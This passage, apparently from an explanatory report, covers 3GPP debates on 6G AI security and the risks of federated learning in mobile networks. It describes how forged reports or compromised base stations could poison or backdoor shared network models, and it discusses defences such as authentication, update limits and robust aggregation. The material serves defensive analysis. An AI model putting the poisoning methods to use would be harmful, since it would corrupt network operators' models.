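The draft is still a working document, and the group has not agreed on all of its contents. For example, its analysis of risks from short control messages on the radio link is marked as reflecting the views of individual companies. These messages include reports of how much data a phone has waiting to send. A scheduler that learned from such reports could also learn from forged ones, whether its training was central or distributed.

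Fourteen companies and institutes, including Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei, backed the 3GPP document *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), which proposed an area on AI. The 3GPP record lists it as "noted", meaning the group acknowledged the text without adopting it. The group did approve the new area on security monitoring at the same meeting. Approving the AI proposal would have settled little by itself, because the text describes the area only as covering the security and privacy of 6G's AI-related architectures. Its sections for threats and requirements are empty, and it doesn't mention poisoning or federated learning.

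The disagreement is partly about what belongs in a standard. Nokia's *Protecting every carriage of the 6G train*, written after SA3's August 2025 meeting, said that everyone accepted the importance of AI security but disagreed about what to standardise and what to leave to manufacturers. In October 2025 Huawei, HiSilicon and Lenovo proposed text to 3GPP that covered authentication and authorisation for AI-capable equipment but called the design and security of the algorithms "implementation specific and out of 3GPP scope".

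That position has a good argument behind it, because a standard that prescribed the median could prevent a manufacturer from using a better rule. The argument is less convincing when several operators train a model together, because they have to agree on how to combine their updates, and each needs some assurance that the server's host follows the agreement. A common standard could provide both the agreement and the assurance.

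SA3 also has to wait for other groups. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* reports that 3GPP's architecture group advanced two competing approaches to AI in May 2026. One would add AI agents to the core, where they would receive requests from users or applications and call existing network functions as tools. Until the group chooses, SA3 can't say exactly which components may change a model or read its data. In April 2026, Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* still described AI security standards as future work. Drafts of TR 33.801-01 after February may have added an AI area.

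### Why a valid identity isn't enough

An intruder who controls a base station's software can also use the station's identity. Even if a chip holds the secret key and never releases it, the intruder can use the software to make the chip sign a false update. The registry then finds a valid profile, the certificate is genuine, and encryption protects the false update from alteration on its way to the server.

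Authentication still makes the attack harder. To repeat Zhang and colleagues' attack in a network with 100 real stations, an attacker would need 20 valid identities instead of 20 cheap radios. Authentication also lets the operator limit each station to one update per round, trace a bad update to its sender and exclude that station later.

Ericsson recommends *zero trust* for 6G, an approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network and places protections as close as possible to what they protect. Ericsson doesn't apply this to federated learning in detail. An operator that did would need to check the updates as well as the senders, for instance with a size limit, a robust aggregation rule and a test on separate data.

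SA3 members have disagreed about compromised equipment in another study, on base stations that connect to the core over a wireless link (WAB nodes). 3GPP records that Nokia and Samsung wanted the study to address detecting compromised nodes and said its agreed objectives included this. Huawei and Ericsson opposed their text. Ericsson also said that China Telecom's separate proposal for detecting such nodes looked like guidance for implementers. It is therefore far from certain that a future standard will tell operators how to recognise a compromised client in federated learning.

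### Warnings and real incidents

The experiments on attacks against network models used simulations, recorded data and small test networks. The real incidents cited by Gajjar et al. and Vassilev et al. involve stolen customer data or systems such as email filters. None of these works documents an attack on a learned model in a live mobile network, but they aren't systematic surveys of incidents, so they can't rule one out.

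A short record without incidents is weak evidence that distributed training is safe. An attack could go unnoticed, because a forecast from a poisoned model looks much like an ordinary bad forecast. There has also been little to attack so far, since federated learning is optional in the 5G core and no live 6G network exists. Even if ten operators had used it for a year, each with an independent 26 per cent chance of being attacked, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of them was.

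In 2026 an advisory council to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, warned that 6G could bring serious new security risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026), the council expects more entry points for attackers as networks rely more on software, cloud systems and AI. It lists algorithm manipulation as one danger and warns that distributed systems could make attacks harder to detect as they happen. Brian Daly of AT&T, who took part in the group, argued that acting early could avoid expensive changes later.

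The council's warning is a forecast by people who know the industry, and it gives operators a good reason to plan defences before they build 6G networks. But Broadband Breakfast mentions no attack on a network's model. The council's concern also covers distributed systems in general, not only distributed training. An operator could run its network on cloud computers in 50 cities and still train every model in one data centre. The warning therefore supports the view that 6G will have a larger attack surface than 5G, but adds little evidence that federated learning would be the cause.

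### When the claim holds

Distributed training clearly widens the attack surface when it gives new parties a way to change a model or read information about its training data. This happens when competing operators who would otherwise train alone train a model together, or when phones that previously contributed nothing join the training. The case is weaker for one operator's authenticated base stations, because they could already send false records to a central trainer, and federated learning may remove a central store of raw data. But federated learning also lets a compromised station send parameters instead of records, and gives an intruder at that station a copy of the model. In this setting, distributed training makes the model easier to corrupt unless the server limits and tests the updates, and even then a backdoor may get through.
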